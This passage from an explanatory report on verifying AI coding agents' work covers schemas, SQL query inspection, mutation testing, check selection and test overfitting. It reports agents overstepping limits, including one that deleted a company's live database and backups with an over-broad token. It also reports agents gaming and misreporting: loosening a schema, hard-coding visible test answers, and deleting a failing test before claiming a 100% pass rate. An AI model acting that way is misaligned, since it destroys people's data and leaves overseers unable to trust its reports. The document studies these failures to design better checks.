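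Researchers are also trying to enforce rules about what a program does. *ChopChop* can restrict a model to programs equivalent to a reference program, and *AGDecode* (2026) uses automated solvers to enforce properties beyond syntax and types. To prevent fault A, someone would still have to supply a correct reference program or write down that an order can have several refunds.

### What compilers and crashes catch

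Compilers and runtime checks reject much faulty code without a description of what the code is for. Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026), in *Unreliable in Practice?*, classified 86,726 programs that seven models wrote for programming contests and that failed one of these checks. Of these, 52,669 did not compile and 34,057 compiled but caused an error when run.

Most of the compilation errors were basic. In C++, 57% came from a missing import, the line that makes a library available. In Java and Rust, about 43% came from values of the wrong type. The most common runtime error was an attempt to read past the end of a list. A model classified the errors, and its labels matched human ones for 81% to 91% of a sample, depending on the language and kind of error.

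The study excludes programs that ran to the end and gave a wrong answer, such as those with faults A and B, so it can't show what share of all faults these checks catch. The results after the models saw the error messages and tried again give some indication. Among programs with a missing import, 12.4% then passed every test, and another 68.0% no longer had that error but still failed tests. So 85% of the programs in which the model fixed the import were still wrong. For the other kinds of compilation error, the figure was between 80% and 93%. These were hard problems for fairly weak models, and a stronger agent would probably do better.

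Whether a fault stops the program can depend on the language. When a result exceeds the largest number a variable can hold, Rust stops with an error if its overflow checks are on. In C, C++ and Java, the program usually continues with a wrong number. Such overflows accounted for 44% of the runtime errors in Rust but about 5% or less in the other three languages. Suppose the shop had a Java program that added up revenue in cents in a standard 32-bit variable. At about $21.5 million, the total would become negative. A schema with a minimum of 0 would catch that, but after enough more sales the total would be positive again, and the schema would accept the wrong total.

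Newer models make fewer of the errors that these checks catch. The most recent model in the study, GPT-oss-120b, produced 102 C++ programs that failed to compile, compared with 2,486 for the weakest, Qwen2.5-14B. Coding agents can also run the compiler themselves and fix the errors it reports before they hand over their work.

### Who wrote the schema

An agent that sees the validator reject `"135"` can correct the report or loosen the schema. The `type` rule can list several types, so changing `"number"` to `["number", "string"]` lets fault C through. The agent may do this in good faith, because it treats text as the right format and the schema as out of date.

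Some tools generate the schema from declarations in the code. If the agent declares `net` as text, the generated schema will require text, so the faulty report passes and a correct one fails. The fault in the code also changes the expected result, as it did in the test that used the shop's own `month_of` function.

A schema written by the people who use the data avoids this weakness. Suppose the shop's accounting program reads the report and adds `net` to other amounts. Its developers know that `net` must be a number, and they can specify that in a schema without seeing the agent's code. If they keep the schema where the agent can't edit it and check the report against it before each release, it will reject fault C. But if the same agent also wrote the accounting program, both programs might treat the figure as text, and the fault would surface only when a third program read the report.

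A team that uses the data needs to describe only the fields it reads. It will usually want to allow extra fields, since otherwise every harmless addition to the report would set off a false alarm. The shop may want a stricter schema, for example to stop an agent from adding customers' email addresses to the report. Each schema's owner should approve changes to it separately from code changes, because loosening the `type` rule is a one-word edit that a reviewer could easily mistake for routine maintenance.

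## Query inspection: what the database was asked and what came back

The schema for the revenue report accepts 235 because 235 is a valid number. Similarly, the database accepted the query behind that number because the query followed the rules of SQL, the language most databases use for requests. A query can follow all of those rules and still request the wrong data. Finding fault A requires reading the query the agent sent and looking at the rows that came back.

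### Why a wrong query looks right

If a query names a column that doesn't exist, the database returns an error message, and an agent can usually fix the name. *Querying an astronomical database using large language models* (2026) tested this with Claude Opus 4.6. After seeing the error messages, the model corrected every error that wasn't a timeout, except for one undefined column. It did not correct queries that ran but returned the wrong data, such as those where it had confused two columns with similar names.

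*Schema-Aware Localisation (SAL)* (2026) examined 174 model-written queries that ran without errors but returned wrong results. An estimated 60–70% added up or counted rows at the wrong level, 15–20% matched tables incorrectly, and another 15–20% left out or reversed a condition.

A join combines rows from two tables when their values match in chosen columns, called the join keys. Grouping collects rows that share values, such as the same customer and month, and reduces each group to one row, usually by adding or counting. A query plan is the list of steps the database generates to run a query.

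### Fault A, step by step

The agent's query joins orders to refunds, groups the result by customer and month, then subtracts. Running it without the grouping shows the intermediate rows.

```sql
SELECT o.id, o.amount, r.amount AS refund
FROM orders o
LEFT JOIN refunds r ON r.order_id = o.id
WHERE o.customer_id = 7;
```

`LEFT JOIN` attaches each refund to its order and keeps orders that have no refund. The result is the three rows shown earlier, two of them for order 1, and the grouping adds up the order amounts in all three.

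The repair totals the refunds for each order before joining.

```sql
SELECT o.customer_id,
       date_trunc('month',
         o.placed_at AT TIME ZONE 'America/New_York') AS month,
       SUM(o.amount) - COALESCE(SUM(r.refunded), 0) AS net
FROM orders o
LEFT JOIN (
  SELECT order_id, SUM(amount) AS refunded
  FROM refunds
  GROUP BY order_id
) r ON r.order_id = o.id
GROUP BY 1, 2;
```

The inner query has at most one row per order, so the join can't repeat an order.

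| Step | Agent's query | Repaired query |
|---|---|---|
| Rows after the join | 3 | 2 |
| Sum of order amounts | 100 + 100 + 50 = 250 | 100 + 50 = 150 |
| Sum of refunds | 10 + 5 = 15 | 15 |
| Net revenue | 235 | 135 |

### Reading the query

An inspection can start with the tables, then move to the join keys, filters and time boundaries. People make mistakes in all of these too. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) audited human-written reference queries from two benchmarks, BIRD and Spider 2.0-Snow, in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*.

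Six of the checked questions asked about the person who posted something on a forum, but the model answers used the table of edits, which records who changed a post. The posts table and the edits table both list users and posts, so the results looked reasonable. Five queries about schools also counted school districts, because the people who prepared the database had marked the column that distinguishes schools from districts as not useful.

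A wrong join key can be just as hard to notice. *SQLens* (2025) gives the example of a query that matched client numbers with account numbers. If both are whole numbers, the database will pair client 12 with account 12 without raising an error, even if the account belongs to someone else.

Jin, Zhu and colleagues found four queries that selected everything between a start date and an end date. The database treated the end date as midnight at the start of that day, so the queries left out nearly all of the last day. A March filter written this way would drop order 2, placed at 20:30 on 31 March. A safer filter selects orders from the start of 1 March up to, but not including, the start of 1 April, both in New York time. Even a careful reader won't notice the missing conversion in fault B unless they know that the shop uses New York time.

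It helps to write down what one row stands for after each step. In the `orders` table, one row is one order. After the agent's join, one row is a refund if the order has any, and an order if it has none. A reader who knows that an order can have several refunds can see, without running anything, that adding up order amounts over these rows could count the same order more than once.

### Counting rows and reconciling totals

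A reader who doesn't know can ask the database. This query counts the joined rows and the different orders among them.

```sql
SELECT COUNT(*) AS joined_rows,
       COUNT(DISTINCT o.id) AS different_orders
FROM orders o
LEFT JOIN refunds r ON r.order_id = o.id
WHERE o.customer_id = 7;
```

It returns 3 joined rows and 2 different orders, so the join has repeated an order. The reader should also compare both numbers with the two orders in the original table. If the agent had written `JOIN` instead of `LEFT JOIN`, which drops orders without a refund, order 1 would appear twice and order 2 not at all. The number of joined rows would match the number of original orders, but the count of different orders would be 1, and the report would show 200 − 15 = 185.

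Extra rows are a fault when the query then adds up a value that belongs to the order, but not when it simply lists refunds, since that list should have one row per refund. It's better to run the counts on a copy of the shop's real data, because a test database may have no order with two refunds.

Reconciliation compares a total with a separately calculated one. The `orders` table alone adds up to 150 and the `refunds` table alone to 15, while the agent's joined rows give 250 and 15. Comparing these parts shows that the order amounts are wrong and the refunds are right, which comparing only the net totals, 235 and 135, would not show. The separate figure must not rely on the agent's join, and should ideally come from outside the database, such as from a statement by the shop's payment processor.

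Large totals can hide the fault. Suppose the shop has 10,000 orders averaging 100, and 1% of them have two refunds. The faulty join then gives gross revenue of 1,010,000 instead of 1,000,000, and someone might attribute the 1% difference to late payments. Comparing totals customer by customer makes the fault obvious. Fault B requires a month-by-month comparison.

### What a query plan shows

Most databases will print the plan for a query if the word `EXPLAIN` comes before it. In plain words, the plan for the agent's query might read:

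```text
Group by customer and month, and add up the amounts
  Join refunds to orders on the order number
    Read the whole refunds table
    Read the whole orders table
```

A database's plan for running a query estimates how many rows each step will produce and how much work it will take. A reviewer can see, for example, that the query will read all ten million rows of a table to find one customer. The plan also names tables that the query text may not mention, because a query can use a view, which is a stored query that looks like a table. The reviewer can then question why a revenue report reads the table of home addresses.

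The plan can't show whether the query answers the shop's question, because the database only looks for an efficient way to return the results the query specifies. The plan for fault B, for example, has the same steps as the plan for a correct query.

In PostgreSQL, `EXPLAIN ANALYZE` runs the query and reports how many rows each step actually produced, which would show three rows coming out of the join. Because it runs the query, using it on a command that deletes orders will delete them.

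### When do two queries mean the same thing?

Someone who already has a trusted query for the same request can compare the agent's query against it. Comparing the text of the two queries is too strict, because the same request can be written in SQL in many ways. For example, sorting dates from latest to earliest and taking the first gives the same date as taking the maximum.

Running both queries on one database is too lenient a test. For example, the agent might notice that the query counts order 1 twice and change `SUM(o.amount)` to `SUM(DISTINCT o.amount)`, which adds each different amount once.

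| Orders | Refunds on the first order | Correct query | Query with `DISTINCT` |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 50 | 10 and 5 | 135 | 135 |
| 100 and 100 | 10 and 5 | 185 | 85 |

On the shop's example customer, the two queries agree by accident, because the two orders happen to be for different amounts.

*Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites* (Zhong, Yu and Klein, 2020) proposed comparing query results on many databases, chosen to distinguish a correct query from nearly correct ones. Two queries are equivalent if they return the same result on every possible database. No program can decide this in general, so the method checks a finite set of databases instead.

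To build the set, a program makes small changes to the trusted query, one at a time. If the query selects people aged 34 or over, one variant selects people over 34, another selects people aged 33 or over, and another drops the age condition. Each query had 94 variants on average. The program then generates random databases that include values from the query and values close to them. It keeps a database only if the trusted query and a variant return different results on it, and they return the same results on every database kept so far. A database with nobody aged exactly 34, for example, gives the same results for "34 or over" and "over 34".

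After 1,000 random databases, the method had separated more than 99% of the variants, keeping about 42 databases per query. The benchmark's original database alone failed to separate 5%. Zhong and colleagues then tested the output of 21 systems that turn questions into SQL. Checking on a single database passed an average of 6.5% of queries that the larger set rejected, and 11% on the hardest questions.

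Random data would be good at exposing fault A. The generator picks an order number at random for each refund, so some orders soon have two refunds, whatever the agent assumed. Random data can also cause false alarms by including cases that could never occur. In a database of basketball games, it might show that the team with more points didn't win, and the check would then reject a sensible query that finds the winner from the scores.

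*SpotIt* (Klopfenstein, He and colleagues, 2025) replaced the random search with a solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a set of logical conditions. The solver looks for a small database, with at most five rows per table, on which two queries give different results. When it finds one, the search usually takes a few seconds.

All these methods need a trusted query. *Optimizing Query Decomposition for Reliable Validation* (Zhang, Roy and Yang, 2026) points out that writing that query is the task the user gave to the model. If the shop already has a correct report, it can use that report's query. Otherwise, the shop could ask someone who has not seen the agent's query to write a second one from the original request, then search for a database on which the two return different results. If that database contains one order with two refunds, a person can easily judge which result is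 right. But if the agent and the second writer both assumed one refund per order and wrote the same join, their queries will return the same result on every database.

### How accurate are generated queries?

Published accuracy depends heavily on the benchmark. When Klopfenstein and colleagues finished their paper, the best score on the public part of BIRD was 76%. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-6 Luna write queries for 305 questions, using a prompting method from 2023, and 62 (20%) passed. Most of these questions came from BEAVER, a benchmark based on company databases, and many needed long queries. The researchers sampled equally from nine question categories, so the result doesn't show how often a model fails on a company's ordinary requests.

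The reference answers used to calculate these scores are often wrong. Jin, Zhu and colleagues found errors in 52.8% of the examples they checked in BIRD and 62.8% of those in Spider 2.0-Snow. These figures include ambiguous questions as well as faulty SQL, but in a random sample of 100 BIRD examples, 41 needed their SQL corrected. Four of the reference answers in Spider 2.0-Snow contained a version of fault A, in which a join or similar operation repeated rows and the query then counted the repeats.

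After the researchers corrected the sample of 100, a system called CHESS rose from 62% to 81%, and from seventh place to joint first. The errors had distorted the ranking. On two questions, for example, the people who wrote the reference queries had forgotten to exclude repeated rows from a count. A system called SFT CodeS-15B made the same mistake and passed, while CHESS correctly excluded the repeats and failed.

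Klopfenstein and colleagues found a similar problem when they used their solver to search for differences between generated queries and the reference answers. The score of the leading system among the ten they tested fell from 71.3% to 57.8%, because 207 queries that had passed the original test failed the new one. Many of those queries were probably right. The researchers examined 50 of this system's differences by hand, and the generated query was the main problem in only 26%. On 36 questions, all ten systems passed the original test but failed the new one. The reference answer was faulty in 31 of those, and the systems were wrong in 2.

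### What helps people notice a wrong query?

People who know SQL don't reliably catch a model's mistakes by reading its query. Ipeirotis and Zheng (2025), in *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases*, gave 20 SQL users 12 questions each. Half wrote their own SQL, and half used a commercial tool based on GPT-4o that wrote a query they could edit. The tool's users were 31% faster but got 46% of the answers right, versus 64% for those who wrote their own SQL. With ten people in each group, the difference in accuracy could be due to chance (p = 0.08). Most wrong answers came from queries that ran without any visible problem, and participants' positive remarks while working did not reliably predict whether they were right.

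Splitting a query into small parts seems to help people spot errors. Zhang and colleagues asked 20 students who knew SQL to judge two queries each, one shown whole and one split into blocks, with a sentence saying what each block should return. The students rejected 4 of 11 wrong queries when they saw them whole and 10 of 11 when they saw them in blocks, and they accepted all the correct queries either way. They spent about 15 minutes on the wrong queries in blocks, compared with 8 on the whole ones. The study used only four different wrong queries, so the effect may be smaller on others.

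How the block descriptions were written may matter as much as the size of the blocks. A model wrote each description from the user's question and the surrounding parts of the query, without seeing the block's own SQL, so a mistake in the block couldn't pass directly into the description that the student compared it with.

The benefit of showing intermediate tables, such as the three rows after the agent's join, is less certain. In *SQLucid* (2024), participants who had only a written explanation of the query completed 4.9 of 8 tasks with 81.6% accuracy, while those who could also see the result of each step completed 5.9 with 83.5% accuracy. The tables seem to have improved speed more than accuracy. A table that lists order 1 twice helps only someone who notices the repetition and knows how it will affect the sum.

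Explanations have not helped in every experiment. *Insights into Natural Language Database Query Errors* (2024) compared step-by-step explanations, diagrams and a dialogue with editing the SQL directly. According to Ipeirotis and Zheng, none of the aids made the 26 participants more accurate or faster, though the participants liked the explanations best. In *Interactive Text-to-SQL Generation via Editable Step-by-Step Explanations* (2023), 14 of 24 participants found generated queries hard to check with two older tools, and one went back to the data to check by hand.

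People may also trust an explanation more than they should. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), which wasn't about SQL, participants agreed with ChatGPT's wrong answer in 9 cases and disagreed in 4. They said its explanations were important for judging its reliability. In *How Do People Debug Complex SQL Queries With LLMs?*, Sullivan, Cao and colleagues (2026) watched 16 people fix queries and found that they trusted the model but varied widely in how much work they gave it.

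For fault A, the agent might explain that its query "adds up each customer's orders for the month and subtracts the refunds". This is what the shop asked for, and it describes the repaired query equally well. The explanation restates what the agent meant to do without giving the number of rows the join returns.

Zhang and colleagues measured how well translating queries back into English works as a check. GPT-5.6 Sol turned each query into a question without seeing the original question, then scored how similar the two were. The table compares this method with three other ways of using the same model.

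| Method | Wrong queries rejected (of 243) | Correct queries rejected (of 62) |
|---|---|---|
| Translate the query back into a question | 43 | 3 |
| Read the whole query | 61 | 6 |
| Read the query in blocks | 97 | 8 |
| Write a small database and expected answer, then run the query | 188 | 33 |

Translation missed 200 wrong queries and gave 89 of them the highest similarity score. Running the query on a made-up example caught far more, but it also rejected over half of the correct queries. About two thirds of the queries that passed this second check were still wrong, because so few of the queries tested were correct. All these figures rely on the benchmarks' reference answers, so some of the queries counted as wrong may have been right.

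Reading in blocks also missed 13 errors that the model caught when it read the whole query. In one, a join kept rows that had no match, and a later grouping turned each of them into an extra row in the result. The join and the grouping were in different blocks, and each looked correct alone. Fault A could be missed in the same way, because "each order with its refunds" fairly describes the agent's join and "total by customer and month" fairly describes its grouping.

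### Queries that change data

A query that changes or deletes data may do permanent damage, while a faulty report can be fixed and run again. Suppose the shop asks an agent to correct the amount of order 2 from 50 to 55. The agent can try the change inside a transaction, a group of commands that the database keeps or cancels together.

```sql
BEGIN;
UPDATE orders SET amount = 55 WHERE id = 2;
SELECT id, amount FROM orders WHERE customer_id = 7;
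ROLLBACK;
```

After the `UPDATE`, the database reports how many rows it changed, which should be 1. If the agent had written `WHERE customer_id = 7`, the count would be 2, and both orders would now be for 55. Changing order 1 by mistake would also give a count of 1, so the `SELECT` is needed to show the new amounts. `ROLLBACK` then undoes the change. To keep it, someone runs the commands again with `COMMIT` instead of `ROLLBACK`.

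A trial like this has limits. In some databases, certain commands, such as deleting a whole table, become permanent at once, even inside a transaction. Cancelling the transaction won't recall an email the software sent in the meantime. The agent can also run `COMMIT` itself, so checking the row count protects the data only if someone else decides whether to keep the change.

The revenue report never needs to change an order, so the shop can give the agent an account that can only read the tables. The database will then reject any other command, whether or not anyone notices a mistake.

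The agent may still have another way to reach the data. Live Science reported in *'I violated every principle I was given'* that on 24 April 2026 the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental firms. The account comes from the company's founder, Jer Crane, who said that customers lost reservations and that some couldn't find records for people arriving to collect their cars.

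Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* describes an agent that was working in a test environment when it ran into a problem with login details and tried to solve it alone. It used an access token intended for a limited purpose, but the token gave broad powers over the company's account with Railway, its hosting provider. One request to Railway deleted the storage volume that held the database. Railway did not ask for confirmation, the backups were on the same volume, and the most recent other copy was months old.

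The agent sent that request to the hosting provider, not the database, so a row count, a transaction or a read-only database account would not have prevented the deletion. A token with narrower permissions would have blocked it, and backups stored elsewhere would have let the company restore its data.

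## Choosing checks that cover each other's misses

None of the checks covered so far catches all four faults in the revenue report. In this table, "if" means that the check catches the fault only under a certain condition.

| Check | Fault A: order counted twice | Fault B: months in UTC | Fault C: text instead of a number | Fault D: permission check deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own tests | No | No | If the agent expected a number | No |
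| Tests based on the specification | If a test order has two refunds | If the specification names New York time and a test order falls late on the last day of a month | If the specification gives the type | If the specification covers access |
| Properties | If the generator gives one order two refunds | If the property compares New York months | If the test does arithmetic that fails on text | If a property covers access |
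| Diff review | If the reviewer knows that an order can have several refunds | If the reviewer knows that the shop uses New York time | If the reviewer notices the conversion to text | If the reviewer reads that file |
| Schema | No | No | Yes | No |
| Query inspection | If the data has an order with two refunds | If the reader knows that the shop uses New York time | No | No |

All four checks that could catch Fault B depend on someone knowing that the shop uses New York time. If nobody knows this, all four will probably miss the fault, though a test that changes the database's time zone setting can expose it anyway. Asking the shop which time zone it uses would improve all four checks, so it would help more than adding a fifth check that depends on the same knowledge.

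### Recording catches on real faults

A team can build a similar table from past faults in its agent's code, with one row per fault and one column per check. The faults should come from rejected changes and repairs made during review as well as from problems in the live system. Every existing check missed the faults that reached the live system, so a table of only those faults would make the existing checks look useless and any new check look better than it is.

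For each fault, the team runs every check on both the work as the agent handed it over and a corrected version. A check has caught the fault if it rejects the faulty version and accepts the corrected one. If it rejects both, the cause may be something else. A model reviewer should review each version several times, because its verdicts vary, and shouldn't have access to the later repair. A person who remembers the fault can't take part.

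Some verdicts will remain uncertain. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, examined how 33 studies decide whether a repair is right. They recommend keeping uncertain cases as a separate result and recording how much correct work a check rejects and what the check costs. They also cite a study of 177 correct repairs, in which a check that required the developers' exact text would have rejected 45 because they were worded differently.

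### Mutation testing

Most teams have too few real faults to fill such a table, so they also plant some. Mutation testing automates this to grade a set of tests. A tool makes a copy of the program with one small change, called a mutant, and runs the tests on it. If any test fails, the tests have killed the mutant; otherwise it survives. The mutation score is the share of mutants that the tests kill.

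*Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues, 2021) describes how Google applies mutation testing to code under review. To create a mutant, the system can replace an arithmetic operator, a comparison or a logical connector such as "and", insert an operator such as "not", or delete a block of statements. It makes at most one mutant per line and shows developers the ones that no test caught. In data on almost 15 million mutants, developers wrote more tests for files that had received more of these reports, and fewer later mutants survived in those files. Projects chose whether to join, so some of the difference may come from the kind of teams that joined.

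Deleting a block of statements could reproduce fault D. If the shop had run the tool on the shared file before the agent edited it, a mutant without the permission check would probably have survived the revenue tests, showing that the shop needed a test for access.

Faults A and B are harder to reproduce this way. The agent's own test has one order of 100 with one refund of 10 and expects 90. Changing the minus sign in the faulty query to a plus gives 110, and changing `=` in the join to `<>` ("not equal") gives 100. The test kills both mutants and scores 100%, although it misses faults A and B. A test that copied the faulty query's result of 235 for the customer with two refunds would also kill both, because the mutants return 265 and 185. The score measures how well tests detect changes to the code, whether or not the original code was correct.

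*Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014) covers 357 faults that developers had fixed in five Java programs. For 73% of the faults, a test that exposed the real fault also killed mutants that the other tests had missed. Another 10% would have needed new or stronger kinds of mutant, and 17% had no connection to mutants. Tests that killed more mutants also tended to catch more real faults, even when they ran the same amount of code. But people made these faults, so the results can't show what the percentages would be for faults caused by an agent's misunderstandings.

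Language models can write more varied mutants. Some of those in *LLMorpheus* (2024) resembled real bugs that a standard tool could not create. But 20% of one model's surviving mutants behaved exactly like the original program, so no test could have detected them. In *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing*, Kiele (2026) also gave the model the existing tests so that it could target what they didn't cover.

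*Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (2026) measures how closely a mutant resembles a real bug by comparing the tests that fail on each. If *M* is the set of tests that fail on the mutant and *B* the set that fail on the bug, the score is

|*M* ∩ *B*| / √(|*M*| × |*B*|).

If nine tests fail on the mutant, four fail on the bug, and three fail on both, the score is 3/√36 = 0.5. A team could use this score to keep only the mutants that resemble its agent's real bugs. It would first need at least one test that exposes each real bug, because a bug that every test misses has no failing tests to compare.

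A more direct way to get realistic faults is to plant the misunderstanding and let the agent write the code. The shop could remove "New York time" from its request, give the request to the agent in a new session and keep the incorrect reports. It should still count real and planted faults separately, because in Mahmud's tests on chip designs, models missed about three times as many real faults as planted ones.

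### When the weaker check is the better addition

Suppose the shop has found 100 faults in 500 pieces of the agent's work, and the agent's own tests catch 60 of them. The shop can add either a review by a second model or a reconciliation of totals against the payment processor's statement.

| Added check | Faults it catches | Of those, missed by the agent's tests | Faults that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
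| None | | | 40 |
| Second-model review | 60 | 10 | 30 |
| Reconciling totals | 30 | 20 | 20 |

The review catches 60 faults, twice as many as reconciliation, but the agent's tests had already caught 50 of those 60. The relevant comparison is on the 40 faults that the tests miss, of which the review misses 30 (75%) and reconciliation misses 20 (50%). In the formula for joint misses, the correlation *ρ* with the agent's tests is 0.58 for the review and −0.36 for reconciliation.

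Even 100 faults leave some doubt about this choice. If the review's 10 new catches and reconciliation's 20 are all different faults, two equally useful checks would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in ten. There is much less doubt if reconciliation also catches all 10 of the review's faults, but then adding the review afterwards would gain nothing. With no overlap, adding it would cut the remaining faults from 20 to 10. The team should therefore recount after each addition, using only the faults that are left. Six checks have only 64 possible combinations, so a short program can compare them all.

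False alarms and running costs can reverse the choice of second check. This example assumes that the agent's tests reject no correct work, so 400 correct pieces and 40 faulty ones reach the second check. It also assumes that each false alarm takes half an hour to investigate.

| | Second-model review | Reconciling totals |
|---|---|---|
| New catches | 10 | 20 |
| False alarms | 20 | 60 |
| Staff time on false alarms | 10 hours | 30 hours |
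| Staff time to run the check | none | 44 hours (6 minutes for each piece) |
| Total staff time | 10 hours | 74 hours |

Reconciliation catches 10 more faults than the review but takes 64 more hours, so it is the better choice only if an escaped fault leads to more than 6.4 hours of work on average. At three hours per fault, the review takes 10 hours and saves 30, while reconciliation takes 74 hours and saves 60. At 20 hours per fault, the review saves a net 190 hours and reconciliation a net 326. The review also incurs the model's usage fees, which these figures leave out. A shop could reasonably use the review for internal charts and reconciliation for figures that go to the tax office.

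Averages also hide faults that do unusual harm. A check that catches only one fault in 100 may still be worth having if that fault exposes customers' data. To account for this, the team can score each row of the table by the harm the fault would do, then add up the scores instead of the number of faults.

### Different verdicts on the same code

In *The Illusion of Safety*, Mahmud, Sikder and colleagues (2026) give a large example of how little checks can agree. They used several tools that look for unsafe code to check 8,918 C++ programs written for 851 programming-contest tasks. Three open-weight models (Gemma 3, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5 Coder) wrote 7,223 of the programs, and people wrote the rest. Sanitizers add checks to a program and report errors, such as reading outside its memory, while it runs. ESBMC, a formal verifier, converts a program into logical formulas and searches all inputs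 for an error, but follows each loop for only ten rounds. Cppcheck, a static analyser, reads the code without running it.

| Tool | AI programs flagged | Human programs flagged | Adjusted odds ratio, AI to human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanitizers | 9.3% | 2.6% | 2.15 |
| ESBMC | 56.9% | 60.1% | 0.75 |
| Cppcheck | 34–46%, depending on the model | 45% | 0.68 |

An odds ratio above 1 means that the tool is more likely to flag AI-written code than human code. By this measure, the models' code is worse than human code on the sanitizers and better on the other two tools. The ratios account for several programs sharing a task. Those for the sanitizers also adjust for test results, and those for Cppcheck adjust for program length.

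Of the 4,962 programs that ran at least one test, both the sanitizers and ESBMC flagged 120, the sanitizers alone flagged 537, and ESBMC alone flagged 1,160. Much of the disagreement arises because ESBMC often ran out of time or could not read the program, and it reached a verdict on only 2,162. It flagged 59% of those 2,162 programs, and 55% of the ones among them that the sanitizers had flagged, so knowing that the sanitizers had flagged a program barely helped predict whether ESBMC would.

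The low overlap between the two tools could come from false alarms as well as from real faults that only one of them catches. A check that rejected programs at random would overlap with any other check no more than chance predicts. ESBMC considers every possible input, including ones that the contest rules exclude. In one program, it found an error that occurs only if the number of items is about minus two billion. Contestants wouldn't call that a fault, although it could matter in software that accepts input from strangers. The sanitizers' findings are more certain, but the sanitizers catch only errors that the tests trigger. ESBMC passed 99 programs in which the sanitizers found an error, including one whose counter overflowed after more than two billion rounds of a loop.

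Human reviews and test results also differ. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, had four maintainers of three open-source projects review 296 AI-written changes without knowing who had written them. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that the maintainers would not have accepted about half of the changes that had passed the SWE-bench tests. The maintainers' acceptance rate was 24 percentage points below the tests' pass rate.

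That figure already allows for the maintainers' inconsistency. METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years before, and they accepted only 68%. Without the adjustment, the gap would be 35 points. The maintainers rejected some AI-written changes because they didn't solve the problem or broke other code, and others for style or for ignoring the project's conventions. The tests didn't check style, so the figure of one half doesn't measure how often they missed faults. The agents, the latest of which used Claude Sonnet 4.5, also had no chance to respond to comments as a human contributor would.

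Tests can miss many wrong changes when none of them covers the behaviour in question. In *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?*, Chong, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) gave models 212 small tasks from the history of eight C projects, then checked the results with static analysis, the projects' tests and manual inspection. For FFmpeg, a video-processing project, they could run the tests on 56 of GPT-4o's 75 changes, and all 56 passed. Inspection found only 10 of the 75 correct, so at least 46 of the changes that passed were wrong. Many of the original fixes had no new test, and in those cases even a change that does nothing will pass.

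Static analysis was misleading in a different way, because it reported fewer problems for the model that made fewer correct changes. It reported 53 problems in Qwen3-Coder's changes and 159 in GPT-4o's, but inspection found 48 correct changes from Qwen3-Coder and 69 from GPT-4o. Qwen3-Coder had returned empty or partial code for 44 tasks, which left less code to analyse. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the other two models were small enough to run on a laptop. All three had a single attempt and couldn't run the code, so current coding agents would probably do much better, but the gap between passing old tests and completing a new task doesn't depend on the model's age.

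### Which check should run first?

If work has to pass every check, the order doesn't change what gets through, provided that nobody edits the work in between. It does change the cost. Suppose check 1 costs *c*₁ and rejects a share *r*₁ of the work, and check 2 costs *c*₂ and rejects *r*₂. Running check 1 first costs *c*₁ + (1 − *r*₁)*c*₂ per piece on average. That is the cheaper order if

*c*₁/*r*₁ < *c*₂/*r*₂.

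In the shop's example, the agent's tests reject 60 of 500 pieces, or 12%, and reconciliation would reject 30 faulty and 60 correct pieces, or 18%. If the tests take the equivalent of one minute, their ratio of time to rejection rate is 1/0.12 = 8.3, compared with 6/0.18 = 33 for reconciliation, so the tests should run first. Compilers, type checkers, schemas and existing tests usually belong at the start for the same reason.

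People's time is better spent on questions whose answers a machine can't look up. For fault B, an accountant could decide which time zone applies before the agent starts. That decision then determines the expected result of a test, so the accountant never has to read the query. A person should also review any change to permissions, even if every mechanical check has passed.

### Repairing code until it passes

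People and agents edit the work between checks. An agent whose code fails a test usually tries again, and each attempt is another chance for faulty code to pass. Suppose a check accepts 10% of faulty work and the agent can't solve the task. If its attempts were independent, there would be a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) that at least one of ten would pass. Real attempts aren't independent, because the agent may repeat one mistake that the check always rejects, or it may use the error messages to work out what the check accepts.

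*Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2025) measured how often code that passes a model's own test fails hidden tests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote both a change and a test for each of 449 real software issues. At first, 229 changes passed the model's test, and 50 of those (22%) failed the benchmark's hidden tests. The model then had up to 15 rounds to repair the other 220 by editing the change or the test. Another 22 passed, of which 14 (64%) failed the hidden tests.

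A pass after repeated repair was therefore much weaker evidence than a pass at the first attempt. Part of the difference must come from the issues, since those that needed repair were probably harder. The repairs helped a little, with a net gain of five solved issues. Hiding the test's text and reporting only pass or fail didn't solve the problem, because 8 of the 14 changes that then passed were wrong. GPT-4o showed a similar pattern, but both models are old.

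Newer agents also do better on the tests they can see than on the ones they can't. In *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), agents built 30 large programs, such as databases and compilers, while running visible tests of individual features. Hidden tests then checked the same features in combination. The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but Claude Code scored 43 to 48 points lower on the hidden ones. More rounds of work did not reliably close the gap, and in several settings the worst cases got worse. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up the answers to the visible tests in a table.

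Combining features is harder than building them separately, so an agent that honestly tried could also fail at it. Zhao and colleagues therefore go too far in treating the whole gap as evidence that agents were gaming the tests. The result is still a warning to a team that stops when the visible tests pass.

*AgentSWE* (2026) found the same problem when agents revised a program over several rounds and selected a version by its results on 10 to 50 visible cases. Over 25 runs, the average gain was 13.1 points on the visible cases and 1.8 on hidden ones. In nine runs, the selected version improved on the visible cases but got worse on the hidden ones. Some of this is luck, because the best of several scores on a small set of cases is likely to overstate how well the program works.

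If the agent can edit the tests, it can also pass by weakening them. In *Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair* (2026), an agent replaced a requirement that a value equal 5 with one that almost any value would meet. In another case, it deleted a test it couldn't get to pass, then reported a 100% pass rate. *Beyond Fail-to-Pass* (2026) describes a subtler risk of improving the test and the code together. The test can adapt to what the code already does, and the code to what the test already accepts, so an error in both stays hidden.

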